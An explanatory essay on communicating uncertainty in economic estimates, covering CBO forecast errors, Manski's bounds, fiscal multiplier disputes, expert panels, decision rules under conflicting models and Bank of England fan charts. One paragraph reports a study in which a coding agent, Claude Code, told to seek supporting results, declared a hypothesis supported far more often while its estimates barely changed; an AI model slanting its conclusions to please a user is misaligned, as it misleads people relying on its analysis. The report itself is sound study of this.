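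A front-page New York Times story from July 2010 is an example of media overreach, or premature or exaggerated reporting. It said that an outstanding kindergarten teacher was worth about $320,000 a year, measured by what a class of pupils would later earn. The research was publicly available only as conference slides, which gave too little detail about the data and assumptions for anyone to judge the figure. A language model's training data may contain hundreds of news stories repeating such a figure and the study itself only once, if at all, but the repetition is not evidence that the figure is right.

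### What the budget office publishes about its errors

Manski expected trust in the CBO's scores to break down eventually. He thought the office should publish a low and a high score for each bill before some "disgruntled group" publicly challenged the scores' credibility. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), he noted a small change. When the CBO scored a 2017 bill to repeal parts of Obamacare, it acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain and described it as lying in the middle of the possible outcomes. But it still gave only one number, a deficit reduction of $337 billion. Manski suggested adding the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes.

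The CBO publishes a good deal about its past errors. Every winter it compares its budget projections with actual results, after removing the effects of laws passed in the meantime, as its director explained to Congress in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel, 2024). Its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 were 6 percent too low for revenue and 2 percent too low for spending, and they overestimated the deficit by 0.7 percent of GDP (CBO, 2026). Some of the error came from the new tariffs of 2025. Excluding customs duties, the revenue error was 4 percent and the deficit error was 0.3 percent of GDP.

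The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) cited the report as a reminder that the office's forecasts are "almost always wrong". Any single figure for an amount in the trillions will almost always be wrong, so it is more useful to know whether the miss was unusually large. *Scoring the Score Keepers*, by OpenTheBooks, another critic of the CBO, found that the office's revenue projections from 1983 to 2024 were also off by 6 percent on average, and were too high about as often as too low. The 2025 miss was therefore ordinary, and readers who had seen the projection with that band around it would have expected a miss of roughly that size. An AI that quotes a CBO revenue projection can add the average error in one sentence.

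CBO keeps a similar record for its economic forecasts. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2023) reports the average error and the two-thirds spread, a band that contains the middle two-thirds of past errors. The next update (CBO, 2025) goes back as far as 1976 and compares CBO's forecasts with those of the administration and private forecasters.

It is harder to compile a record of accuracy for bills' scores. A score is an estimate of the difference between the deficit with the law and the deficit without it, and only one of these happens. OpenTheBooks considers the routine forecasts generally reliable and the scores of several major laws very inaccurate, but nobody can observe what the deficit would have been if Congress had rejected those laws. A range for a score therefore has to come mainly from trying different assumptions.

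### Bounds on an employment rate

Bounds are the lowest and highest values compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose a government wants to know how many participants in a training programme have jobs a year later. Researchers trace 80 percent of them, and 60 percent of the people they trace have jobs. If q is the share with jobs among the people they could not trace, then

employment rate = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q = 0.48 + 0.2q

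The data contain no information about q, the share of the missing people who found work. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the employment rate lies between 48 and 68 percent. Many analysts would report 60 percent, which assumes that the missing people found work as often as the others. The table shows how far this assumption and some weaker ones narrow the range.

| Assumption about the people not traced | Share of them with jobs | Employment rate of all participants | How the assumption could fail |
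|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 48–68% | – |
| They did no better than the people traced | 0–60% | 48–60% | Some moved away to take good jobs |
| They did no better, and at least 30% found work, as in an earlier programme | 30–60% | 54–60% | They moved away for jobs, or jobs are scarcer now |
| They did exactly as well as the people traced | 60% | 60% | People without work avoid the researchers, or people with work are too busy |

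Each narrower answer depends on a claim that someone could reasonably dispute. A minister who accepts only the claim that the missing people did no better can use the range of 48 to 60 percent without narrowing it further.

Now suppose a lottery decided who got a place, and the researchers traced everyone who lost and found that half have jobs. Without any assumption about the missing participants, the programme's effect on employment lies between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 18. The effect is positive if more than 10 percent of the missing participants have jobs, because 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Most officials can judge whether that is likely, so the AI does not need to assume a value for q.

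Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin analyzed data on young offenders in Utah, where researchers disagreed about whether confinement leads to more or less reoffending than treatment outside an institution. They started with no assumptions about how judges choose sentences and could draw only weak conclusions. When they assumed that judges choose whichever sentence makes reoffending least likely, the data suggested that confining everyone would increase reoffending. When they assumed that judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggested that confining everyone would reduce it. Two researchers who each published only one of these results would have confidently contradicted each other using the same records. Manski recommends reporting such results in layers, from the most believable assumptions to the least.

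### How to report an estimate

An estimate should have only as many digits as the evidence supports. If a law's estimated effect is $138 billion but the true effect could be half or twice that, the last digit means nothing, and "between about $70 billion and $280 billion" is more accurate. An AI should keep all the digits while it calculates and round only at the end, since rounding at every step adds errors. It should quote official figures as published, so that the user can find them, and then say how rough they are. Figures set by law, such as a tax rate of 12.5 percent, are exact and don't need rounding.

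A confidence interval usually covers only sampling error, which comes from the chance involved in drawing a sample. If the training programme had 1,000 participants and the researchers traced 800, the 95 percent confidence interval around their 60 percent would run from about 56.6 to 63.4 percent. With 100,000 participants it would shrink to between 59.7 and 60.3 percent, but the bounds would still be 48 to 68 percent because a fifth of the participants would still be missing. Manski argues that the main difficulty is often a problem like this, which remains however large the sample. He also points out that when American statistical agencies publish figures on growth, unemployment and income, they measure sampling error only occasionally and other errors not at all. An AI that quotes a confidence interval should therefore mention the problems the interval leaves out, such as missing people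 or a doubtful comparison group.

An AI should give a best guess alongside the range when it has a reason to prefer one value, such as a long record of past forecasts. The midpoint of the bounds on the employment rate, 58 percent, is no more likely than 55 or 62 percent without more information about the missing people. If a form or budget rule requires a single number, the AI can supply one and explain how it chose it. British government departments, for example, must give a central estimate as well as upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed legislation.

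To find the assumption that matters most, an AI can vary one assumption at a time within plausible limits and see how much the estimate changes. Suppose each place in the training programme costs $6,000. If the missing participants found work as often as the others, the programme raised employment by 10 points, and each additional job cost $60,000. If only 30 percent of them found work, the gain was 4 points and each job cost $150,000. A 10 percent error in the cost of a place would change the $60,000 estimate by only $6,000. The AI should therefore mention the missing participants before the possible error in cost. It should also suggest tracing another fifty of them before the government expands the programme, which a minister shown only "$60,000 per job" would have no reason to consider. Varying one assumption at a time can miss the effect of two being wrong together, so the AI should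 also test the most likely combinations.

### Do ranges reduce trust?

Many economists object that decision-makers don't want ranges. In a story that Manski says may be apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988 that "the client needs a point", and Holtz-Eakin expected Congress to be highly displeased if the CBO gave it ranges. Officials may also fear that reporting uncertainty would put their budgets at risk. Manski quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wrote in 1963 that Congress had more than once threatened the funding of statistics it suspected of being inaccurate.

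Manski answers that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason to think policymakers less capable. He takes more seriously the argument that Congress consists of many people with conflicting goals, and that better information does not always lead such a group to better decisions. A shared number, even a doubtful one, can at least let the two parties argue about the same thing. That gives an official scorekeeper a reason to keep publishing a point estimate, but little reason to hide the range. The argument does not apply to an AI that answers one person's question.

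Researchers have tested whether giving a range reduces trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

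The researchers pooled all four experiments and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and the verbal hedge by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by a negligible 0.03 with the range and by 0.21 with the hedge. The team then tried a range on the BBC News website, where some of 1,531 readers saw that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9 percent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers considered the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did.

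When an article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range between 17,000 and 215,000, people trusted the number about as much as they did without the range. When the article gave only the range, trust fell by more than a third of a standard deviation, which supports giving a best guess where there is one. Adding only the word "estimated" did not affect trust, but it did not make readers notice any uncertainty either. A language model that writes "approximately" before every figure is therefore unlikely to make users aware of the uncertainty.

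People who assumed a number was exact should trust it less after learning that it isn't. The argument for ranges is that they show the number is inexact while only slightly reducing trust in its source.

Later studies mostly agree, although they find that hedging reduces trust less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17 percent of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal hedge lowered it by 0.26. Only the hedge reduced trust in the source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range did not measurably reduce trust, even when the figure was a forecast. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust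 in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the largest summary so far of effects on trust in the source, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Most of those studies used invented situations without real communicators.

It is less settled whether prior beliefs change how people react to uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people for and against immigration reacted alike to a range around migration figures. But *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that reactions differ depending on whether the evidence fits people's beliefs. The study's hypothesis was that people would lose more trust when uncertainty was attached to evidence they already agreed with. An AI may therefore disappoint users most when it adds a range to a figure they hoped to hear,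 and leaving the range out for that reason would be a form of flattery.

Most of these experiments measured trust just after people had read the number, before anyone knew whether it was right. *Anchors aweigh* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) also tested people in Britain after a forecast had missed. Participants saw a central bank's inflation forecast for an imaginary economy, either as a single line or as a fan chart, which adds bands for the likely outcomes. They made their own forecasts, learned that inflation had differed from the bank's forecast, and could then revise. At first, people who had seen the single line stayed closer to the bank's forecast, by 0.03 percentage points. After a large miss in which inflation rose away from the bank's longer-term forecast, people who had seen the fan chart stayed closer, by 0.25 points. This advantage was no longer statistically significant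 once the bank published a new forecast, so the experiment does not show lasting protection. It does suggest that, for an adviser who will sometimes be wrong, the benefit of showing a range outweighs the drawback.

Neither this team nor van der Bles and Kerr tested figures from a language model. People may expect a computer to know the exact answer and react more strongly to a range, or they may hardly notice the range in a long reply.

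### Ranges that are too wide

An adviser can also avoid error by giving ranges too wide to be useful. A forecast that inflation next year will be between −5 and 20 percent is nearly certain to be right, but no central bank could use it. Developers could accidentally encourage such forecasts if they penalised a language model for missing the true value but not for excessive width. McMahon and colleagues avoided this problem with their human participants by using a scoring method that would also work for an AI. They paid participants for a range that contained the true value, and paid more if it was narrow.

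*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, notes that people may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones, which tempts an adviser to shrink them. Readers may also overlook a range's width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure without further explanation, people found the number about equally uncertain. An AI should therefore say what its range covers, for example eight out of ten likely outcomes or every value the data allow, and whether that range is wide for this kind of question.

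Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If only 40 percent of the people who lost the lottery had jobs, the bounds of 48 to 68 percent for participants would show that the programme helped, whatever happened to the missing ones. If 50 percent had jobs, the same bounds would leave the question open, and the AI would have to explain which assumption would settle it.

Sometimes there is no usable estimate. In the 1990s the RAND Corporation calculated that reducing American cocaine use by 1 percent through drug control in the producing countries would cost an additional $783 million. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting drugs there could achieve the same reduction for a few tens of millions a year. Officials cited the RAND study to argue for treating drug users, and a congressional subcommittee chairman cited the other to argue for interception. A National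 Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy. An AI asked about the cost should report that conclusion and explain what data a better estimate would require. Giving a range of "between $30 million and $783 million" would still be false precision, because neither study provides any reason to believe that the true cost lies within it.

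## Reporting disagreement between schools and economic models

The two cocaine studies conflicted because neither was sound. Careful economists also disagree, for example about the fiscal multiplier. Salmon (2025), in *The Government Spending Multiplier*, found published estimates from −3 to 3. A finance minister could not plan a budget with that range, because it leaves open even whether public spending raises or lowers national output. But most of the estimates are much closer together, and economists can explain many of the others.

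### Why the schools predict different multipliers

The simplest argument for a large multiplier comes from textbook Keynesian economics, which assumes that output depends on how much people want to buy. Suppose households spend half of every extra dollar they earn. If the government buys $100 of goods, the sellers earn $100 and spend $50 of it, the people they buy from spend $25, and so on. Output rises by

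100 + 50 + 25 + … = 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200

so the multiplier is 2. Imports, taxes and higher interest rates all make the later rounds smaller.

Real-business-cycle economists instead use models in which prices and wages adjust quickly, so no workers are idle for lack of demand. Whatever the government buys is no longer available to households, who also expect to pay for it in taxes. They feel poorer, consume less and work more. The extra work raises output, but usually by less than the government spends.

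New Keynesian economists combine the two approaches. Their households plan ahead, but firms change prices slowly, so demand affects output for a while. Ramey (2019), in *Ten Years after the Financial Crisis*, points out that the standard version still tends to give a multiplier below one. The multiplier can exceed one if many households spend nearly everything they receive, or if the central bank doesn't raise interest rates in response. *The Evolution of Spending Multiplier Economics* (2026), a review of research since the 1980s, likewise reports that real-business-cycle and basic New Keynesian models do not produce multipliers above one, while newer models with differing households or imperfect planning produce larger effects.

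An AI that writes "New Keynesians expect a large multiplier" is wrong about the standard New Keynesian model. Instead of the school, it should name the assumptions behind the estimate, such as how many households have no savings and what the central bank is likely to do. A minister can look into those assumptions, but can't do much with the fact that two schools disagree.

### What the estimates depend on

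In 2011 Ramey concluded that the American multiplier for temporary, deficit-financed purchases was probably between 0.8 and 1.5, though the data were consistent with anything from 0.5 to 2. By 2019, after many more studies, most estimates of the average multiplier in developed countries lay between 0.6 and 1. Later work fits this range. *AI Meets Fiscal Policy* (Das, Furceri and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to identify government spending decisions in 64 countries from country reports going back to 1952, and found a median multiplier of 0.7 over periods of up to two years. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (Chudziak, 2026) also found mostly values below one in the six largest economies in the European Union.

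Estimates of how much tax cuts raise output differ by method. Studies that use historical records to find tax changes unrelated to the state of the economy mostly imply that a dollar of tax cuts adds $2 to $3 to output. New Keynesian models usually give less than $1. Ramey left this conflict unresolved, and an AI should also report both results rather than settle on a figure in between, such as $1.50.

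An average multiplier may not apply to the programme a minister has in mind. Among the conditions that might change the multiplier, economists disagree most about slack, meaning idle workers and factories that a government can use without taking them from anyone else. In 2012 Alan Auerbach and Yuriy Gorodnichenko estimated a multiplier of 2.2 in recessions and −0.3 in expansions. Ramey reports that results like these often disappeared after small changes in method, and that the more robust methods generally gave multipliers of one or less, even in bad times. But Das and colleagues again found larger multipliers in downturns. Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of slack. In *Desperate times call for desperate measures* (2019), multipliers stayed below one when slack meant unemployment above 6.5 percent, but were much higher when it meant unemployment above about 12 percent.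 American unemployment has rarely been that high since the 1930s, so the second result is weak evidence about ordinary recessions.

The evidence on interest rates is somewhat stronger. A central bank normally raises its rate when public spending increases demand, and the higher rate discourages private spending. When rates are stuck near zero, the bank may not raise them for years, and any rise in expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper in real terms. Ramey cites estimated multipliers for such periods of about 1.5 in the United States and 1.5 to 2.5 in Japan. Those estimates would be a poor guide to American stimulus in the autumn of 2026, because the Fed had just raised its rate.

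The effect also depends on the type of spending. In the Hoover Institution's *Do Stimulus Checks Actually Stimulate the Economy?*, Ramey explains that the 2008 tax rebates had only a limited effect on total consumer spending. Government purchases tend to have a larger effect in the short term, and infrastructure can have a larger effect over time. An AI asked about a building programme could start from a multiplier of 0.6 to 1, then explain which features of the programme and the economy would raise or lower it.

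### Tracing a dispute to its source

When two estimates conflict, it helps to ask what the economists would have to change for their answers to agree. Sometimes it is only the method of calculation. Ramey analyzed one set of American data from 1939 to 2015 and got a multiplier as high as 2.2 with an older method, but less than 0.8 with the methods she recommends.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a programme raises government spending by $10 billion in its first year, $20 billion in its second and $30 billion in its third, and output rises by $8 billion, $16 billion and $24 billion in the same years. Dividing the last year's gain in output by the first year's spending gives 24/10, or 2.4. Dividing the total gain by the total spending gives 48/60, or 0.8. The higher figure leaves out $50 billion of the spending, so a minister should use the lower one.

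In other cases the data differ, or economists date the same events differently. Chudziak describes a dispute about whether households consume more or less after the government increases military spending. One group of economists looked for unexpected rises in spending and found that consumption went up. Another dated each military build-up from when the news broke and found that consumption went down. Ramey showed in 2011 that professional forecasters had already predicted many of the "unexpected" rises, so the first group was measuring the effect several quarters too late. When Ramey delayed the news dates, the second method gave the first group's result. Few disputes in economics have such a clear test, and even here the estimated spending multiplier varied from 0.6 to 1.2 depending on whether the sample included the two world wars.

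Economists may also be answering different questions. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich compared states that received more money from the 2009 American stimulus with states that received less. He found that each $100,000 created about two jobs lasting a year, and argued that the national multiplier was at least 2. But his method gave North Dakota as much weight as California and did not count the extra money that state and local governments spent in response. Ramey weighted the states by population, which reduced the estimate to 1.15 jobs, and then counted all the spending, which reduced it to 0.89. That implies a multiplier of about 0.9.

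Ramey's correction mostly shows that state comparisons are weak evidence for a high national multiplier, and an AI should describe them that way. It does not prove Chodorow-Reich wrong. The standard error of Ramey's final estimate is 0.45, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 1.8 jobs, and Ramey also warns that a few large states dominate the result.

Two different estimates can also both be right if they cover different time horizons. In one study in Ramey's survey, the multiplier for public investment was 0.4 in the short run and 1.6 in the long run. In research from DIW Berlin, a German economic institute, extra government consumption is better suited to steadying output in the short term, while tax cuts can have the larger effect over a longer period, so ministers with different time horizons could cite the same research for different policies.

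Varying one assumption at a time also shows which source of disagreement matters most. Somaiya and Holden (2026) did this in *Why is the economic impact of climate change so uncertain?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They put the full range of plausible temperature paths through one formula for economic damage, and the loss ranged from 0 to 7 percent of GDP. They concluded that the choice of formula creates more uncertainty than the path of the climate does. If the economists would still disagree after settling these questions, they probably disagree about values, such as how much debt today's workers may leave to later taxpayers.

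### When economists share the same data

Even economists who agree on the question and the data can get different answers. In a many-analysts study, many teams independently use the same data to answer the same question. The largest in applied microeconomics is probably *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025). In it, 146 teams used the same census survey to estimate how much DACA, an American programme that protects from deportation some people who arrived illegally as children, increased the share of eligible people who work full-time.

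Each team did the task three times. In the first round, teams could design the study as they liked. In the second, the organizers specified which groups to compare. In the third, the organizers also supplied data they had already cleaned by correcting errors, defining variables and deciding which people to include.

The organizers measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates. It was 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third. The unexpected increase in the second round came largely from teams that did not fully follow the prescribed design. Cleaning the data centrally seems to have reduced disagreement, although the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant. The researchers' background and experience did not explain their results. A confidence interval from any one team would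 not reflect this disagreement, so an AI that relies on a single study should look for others that made different choices.

An AI can also run many analyses itself. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same financial market data, and they also disagreed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran two coding agents 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of human researchers. When the team told one agent, Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. An AI should therefore decide what would count as support before it sees the results, and report its estimates along with its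 conclusion.

Running more analyses on the same dataset does not produce more evidence. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) makes this point about human teams, whose results all contain the dataset's sampling error. Fifty AI analyses of one dataset can likewise agree and all be wrong if the sample happened to be unusual.

### Expert panels and false balance

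An AI can use an expert panel to find out how many economists hold a view. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls three panels of senior professors at leading American and European universities. Panelists read a short statement and can agree, disagree or say they are uncertain. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The center publishes each vote with the panelist's name.

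In 2012 the Clark Center asked its American panel whether the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010. 80 percent agreed and 4 percent disagreed. After weighting by confidence, agreement rose to 93 percent. Almost all of the increase came from excluding panellists who did not answer, rather than from supporters' greater confidence. The Clark Center's *Methodology* explains that the unweighted figures include these panellists and the weighted ones do not.

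The panel agreed much less about whether the stimulus would be worth its cost. Only 46 percent thought it would, 12 percent disagreed and 27 percent were uncertain. Austan Goolsbee, who had advised Obama, commented that the answer depended on how much one valued avoiding a short-run collapse compared with the long-term costs. Nancy Stokey of Chicago asked, "How can anyone imagine this question is answerable?" An AI that reports "economists agree that the stimulus worked" combines a claim that nearly all of them accepted with one that fewer than half did. Anil Kashyap, one of the economists who set up the panel, called the statement in the first vote "an incredibly low bar". That vote also doesn't measure the size of the multiplier, since economists could agree with the statement whether they thought the multiplier was 0.3 or 2.

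The panel has other limits. In *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) note that its American members came from just seven departments and that some questions were "softballs", with answers found in any textbook. On 30 percent of the questions, nobody took the side opposite the most common answer. Studies that compare language models' answers with the panel's votes have the same limits.

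Researchers disagree about whether politics affects the votes. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found no evidence of opposing camps in the panel's first 80 questions. Only 6 percent of answers went against the majority, and these were rarest on topics with a large literature. Van Gunten and colleagues applied a different statistical method to more questions and found a spectrum from favouring free markets to favouring government intervention. It explained only 10 to 12 percent of the variation, but panellists' positions on it were related to their departments and party ties. Opinions on whether the stimulus was beneficial were part of this pattern. So economists can apparently agree on most questions and still lean in predictable directions on the rest.

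The economist Dani Rodrik accepted the panel's verdict on unemployment, but warned in *Is economic consensus a good thing?* (2014) that economists often mistake "a model for the model". Before the 2008 financial crisis, economists had models of bubbles and bank runs but neglected them in favour of models that assumed efficient markets. A poll at the time would probably have shown broad agreement and given the public what Rodrik calls a "false sense of security". An AI that reports a consensus should therefore also state the conditions under which that consensus holds. For example, most economists agree that tariffs reduce a country's welfare, but Rodrik points out that this may not hold in industries where producing more lowers costs.

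The opposite mistake is false balance, presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A television debate between an economist who thinks the stimulus lowered unemployment and one who doesn't would suggest an even split, when the panel divided 20 to 1. Such debates are easy to arrange. Bet On It's *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* quotes Justin Wolfers's complaint that somebody will always argue for any position and may sound more respectable by claiming to be an economist. Quoting the multiplier as "between −3 and 3" without saying where most estimates lie has a similar effect.

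To tell a real division from a fringe dissent, an AI should first check that the dissenters reject the claim in dispute. An economist who thinks the stimulus was wasteful may well agree that it lowered unemployment. The AI should then look at whether the dissenters have published data and methods that others can check, and what those checks found. The disagreement about multipliers in recessions passes this test. Several teams have found high multipliers, others have found that those results depend on details of the method, and economists were still debating the question in 2026. Dissenters who keep repeating a claim without addressing a known error in it do not deserve equal space.

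The number of dissenters matters less than how well others have tested the majority view. When Card and Krueger questioned the belief that minimum wages must reduce employment, they opposed a large majority, but with data anyone could examine. An even split may also reflect a lack of research rather than two opposing schools. The most divided vote in Gordon and Dahl's sample was about whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports. There was hardly any research on the question and no obvious party line, so "nobody has studied this much" would have been a better summary than "economists are divided".

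### Choosing a policy when economic models conflict

A minister may have to decide before economists settle the dispute. Suppose a full spending programme would produce a net loss of $40 billion if the multiplier is low and a net benefit of $60 billion if it is high. The government could also carry out only part of the programme, which would reduce the loss or benefit in proportion.

The most common method is to average the results, weighting each economic model by how likely it is to be right. With equal weights, the full programme is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40, or $10 billion, and half the programme is worth $5 billion, so the government should spend the full amount. It should do so whenever the high multiplier has more than a 40 percent chance of being right, because at 40 percent the expected gain equals the expected loss (0.4 × 60 = 0.6 × 40). The weights can be based on how well each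 model has forecast in the past. Two models that share most of their equations should not together get twice the weight of one independent model.

Averaging recommends all or nothing here because each extra dollar has the same expected benefit. In 1967 William Brainard showed why a policymaker might stop earlier when large misses are disproportionately harmful, as in the loss function with squared gaps. Suppose output is $100 billion too low and the multiplier is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average is 1, so spending $100 billion seems exactly right, yet it is sure to miss by $50 billion in one direction or the other. In general, the spending that makes the average squared miss smallest is

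spending = m × gap / (m² + v)

where m is the average multiplier and v is its variance, a measure of how far it may lie from the average. Here m is 1 and v is 0.25, so the government should spend 100/1.25, or $80 billion. Economists often cite Brainard as an argument for caution in general, but the result depends on what is uncertain. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that a central bank unsure how long inflation will persist may have reason to respond more strongly.

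Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed robust control for policymakers who have one economic model and suspect it is somewhat wrong. The policymaker chooses the policy that does best when an imagined opponent alters the model in the most damaging way within a set limit. This protects against small errors in the model, but real-business-cycle and Keynesian models differ by more than that. Andrew Levin and John Williams found in 2003 that an interest-rate rule designed for one model can do very badly in another. They found rules that did tolerably well in all the competing models they tested only when the central bank cared substantially about both inflation and output. A minister could apply the same idea to the spending programme by ruling out any loss above $20 billion, which would allow at most half the programme.

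Minimax regret needs neither weights nor a limit on losses. Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved if the minister had known which economic model was right. If the government carries out a share s of the programme and the multiplier turns out low, it loses 40s when it could have lost nothing. If the multiplier turns out high, it gains 60s when it could have gained 60, so its regret is 60 × (1 − s). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

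40s = 60 × (1 − s), so s = 0.6

The government carries out 60 percent of the programme, and its regret is $24 billion either way.

| Rule | Share of programme | Net result if multiplier is low ($ billion) | Net result if multiplier is high ($ billion) | Largest regret ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 100% | −40 | +60 | 40 |
| Minimax regret | 60% | −24 | +36 | 24 |
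| Lose no more than $20 billion | 50% | −20 | +30 | 30 |
| Make the worst case as good as possible | 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret is useful when nobody can defend any particular weights, but it is sensitive to which economic models the adviser includes. Suppose the AI adds a fringe model under which the full programme would lose $240 billion. Using minimax regret, it would then recommend only 20 percent of the programme, however unlikely that model is. If it instead averaged the models, giving the fringe one a weight of 2 percent and splitting the remaining weight equally among the others, it would still recommend the full programme. False balance can change the recommended policy as well as the description of the debate, so an AI that uses minimax regret should explain why it included each model.

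The rules also differ in how they weigh losses, and no data can show which weighting is right. Minimax regret treats a missed gain of $24 billion as being as bad as a $24 billion loss. A government close to a debt crisis would probably disagree, while one that makes hundreds of similar decisions might prefer to average, since its gains and losses will partly even out. An AI that averages without mentioning it has therefore made a value judgment for the minister. It could write instead: "If you think the high multiplier has at least an even chance and the budget can absorb a $40 billion loss, the full programme is the better bet. If you can't put a probability on it and would regret a missed gain as much as a loss, carrying out about 60 percent of the programme is the better choice. If a loss of more than $20 billion would be unacceptable, the programme should stop at half."

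## How central banks communicate uncertainty

Central banks also have to choose a policy before economists settle their disputes, and they explain their choices in public several times a year. The Bank of England is a useful example because it recently changed how it communicates uncertainty, and British economists argued openly about the change. From 1996 it mainly used probabilities to show how uncertain its forecasts were. It now relies more on scenarios, which are paths the economy could take under stated assumptions.

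### How a fan chart works

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) set its main interest rate, Bank Rate, aiming to keep inflation at 2 percent. Since February 1996 the Bank has drawn its inflation forecast as a fan chart, a set of coloured bands that widen with time. In the current version, inflation should fall in the darkest band 30 times out of 100, somewhere in the fan 90 times, and anywhere outside it the other 10.

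The original design needed three ingredients for each future quarter. The mode is the single most likely inflation rate. The spread measures how far from the mode inflation could plausibly end up, and the skew shows whether a big miss is more likely on one side. The Bank combined them in a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. If m is the mode, s₁ the spread below it and s₂ the spread above it, the height of the curve at an inflation rate x is

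- for x below m: A × exp(−(x − m)² / (2s₁²))
- for x above m: A × exp(−(x − m)² / (2s₂²))

where A = √(2/π) / (s₁ + s₂), which makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that

- chance of landing above the mode = s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)
- mean = m + √(2/π) × (s₂ − s₁)

Suppose the mode of next year's inflation forecast is 3.0 percent, with a spread of 0.8 points below and 1.2 points above. The chance of inflation above the mode is 1.2/2.0, or 60 percent, and the mean is 3.0 + 0.798 × 0.4, or about 3.3 percent. Inflation has a 24 percent chance of exceeding 4 percent but only an 8 percent chance of falling below 2 percent. If the spread were 1.0 points on both sides, each of those chances would be 16 percent and the mean would be 3.0 percent.

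"The inflation forecast is 3 percent" is ambiguous when the risks are lopsided. A retiree whose pension doesn't rise with prices should pay more attention to the mean of 3.3 percent, because it accounts for the chance that inflation will be much higher.

### The Bernanke review and its critics

British inflation passed 11 percent in October 2022, well above the peak the Bank of England had expected. The following July, the Bank's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report made 12 recommendations. Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* reprints them with 28 replies from economists who follow the Bank.

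Several recommendations dealt with the Bank's software and economic models, but Aikman considered the proposal to replace fan charts with scenarios the key change. Bernanke wrote that the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", conveyed little that the Bank could not tell readers more directly, and received little public attention. According to Aikman, the Bank based the bands on past forecast errors and the committee's judgment, not its economic model. So readers could tell from a skew towards high inflation that the committee was worried, but not whether the concern was oil, wages or the exchange rate.

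Bernanke thought that alternative scenarios would help the public understand which risks the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee was guarding against. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast, because it assumes that Bank Rate will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the committee disagrees with that path. A forecast that inflation will end up below the 2 percent target suggests that markets expect higher interest rates than the target requires, but few members of the public would read it that way.

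Some of the economists accepted that the fan charts needed improvement but doubted that scenarios could serve the same purpose. Charles Goodhart, a former MPC member, pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Kate Barker, another former member, thought scenarios were less suited to uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through the economy. Ben Nabarro of Citi worried that a range of scenarios would make it easier for committee members to "duck" the main strategic questions.

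Aikman's point about accountability seems the most serious. If the Bank's bands are right, inflation should land in the darkest one about 30 percent of the time over many years, and anyone can check whether it does. A scenario without a probability can't be checked this way. Aikman and Barwell also quoted an unnamed economist who thought the format had little to do with the inflation surge. In this view, the Bank's judgments about the economy would have driven its policy however it presented them.

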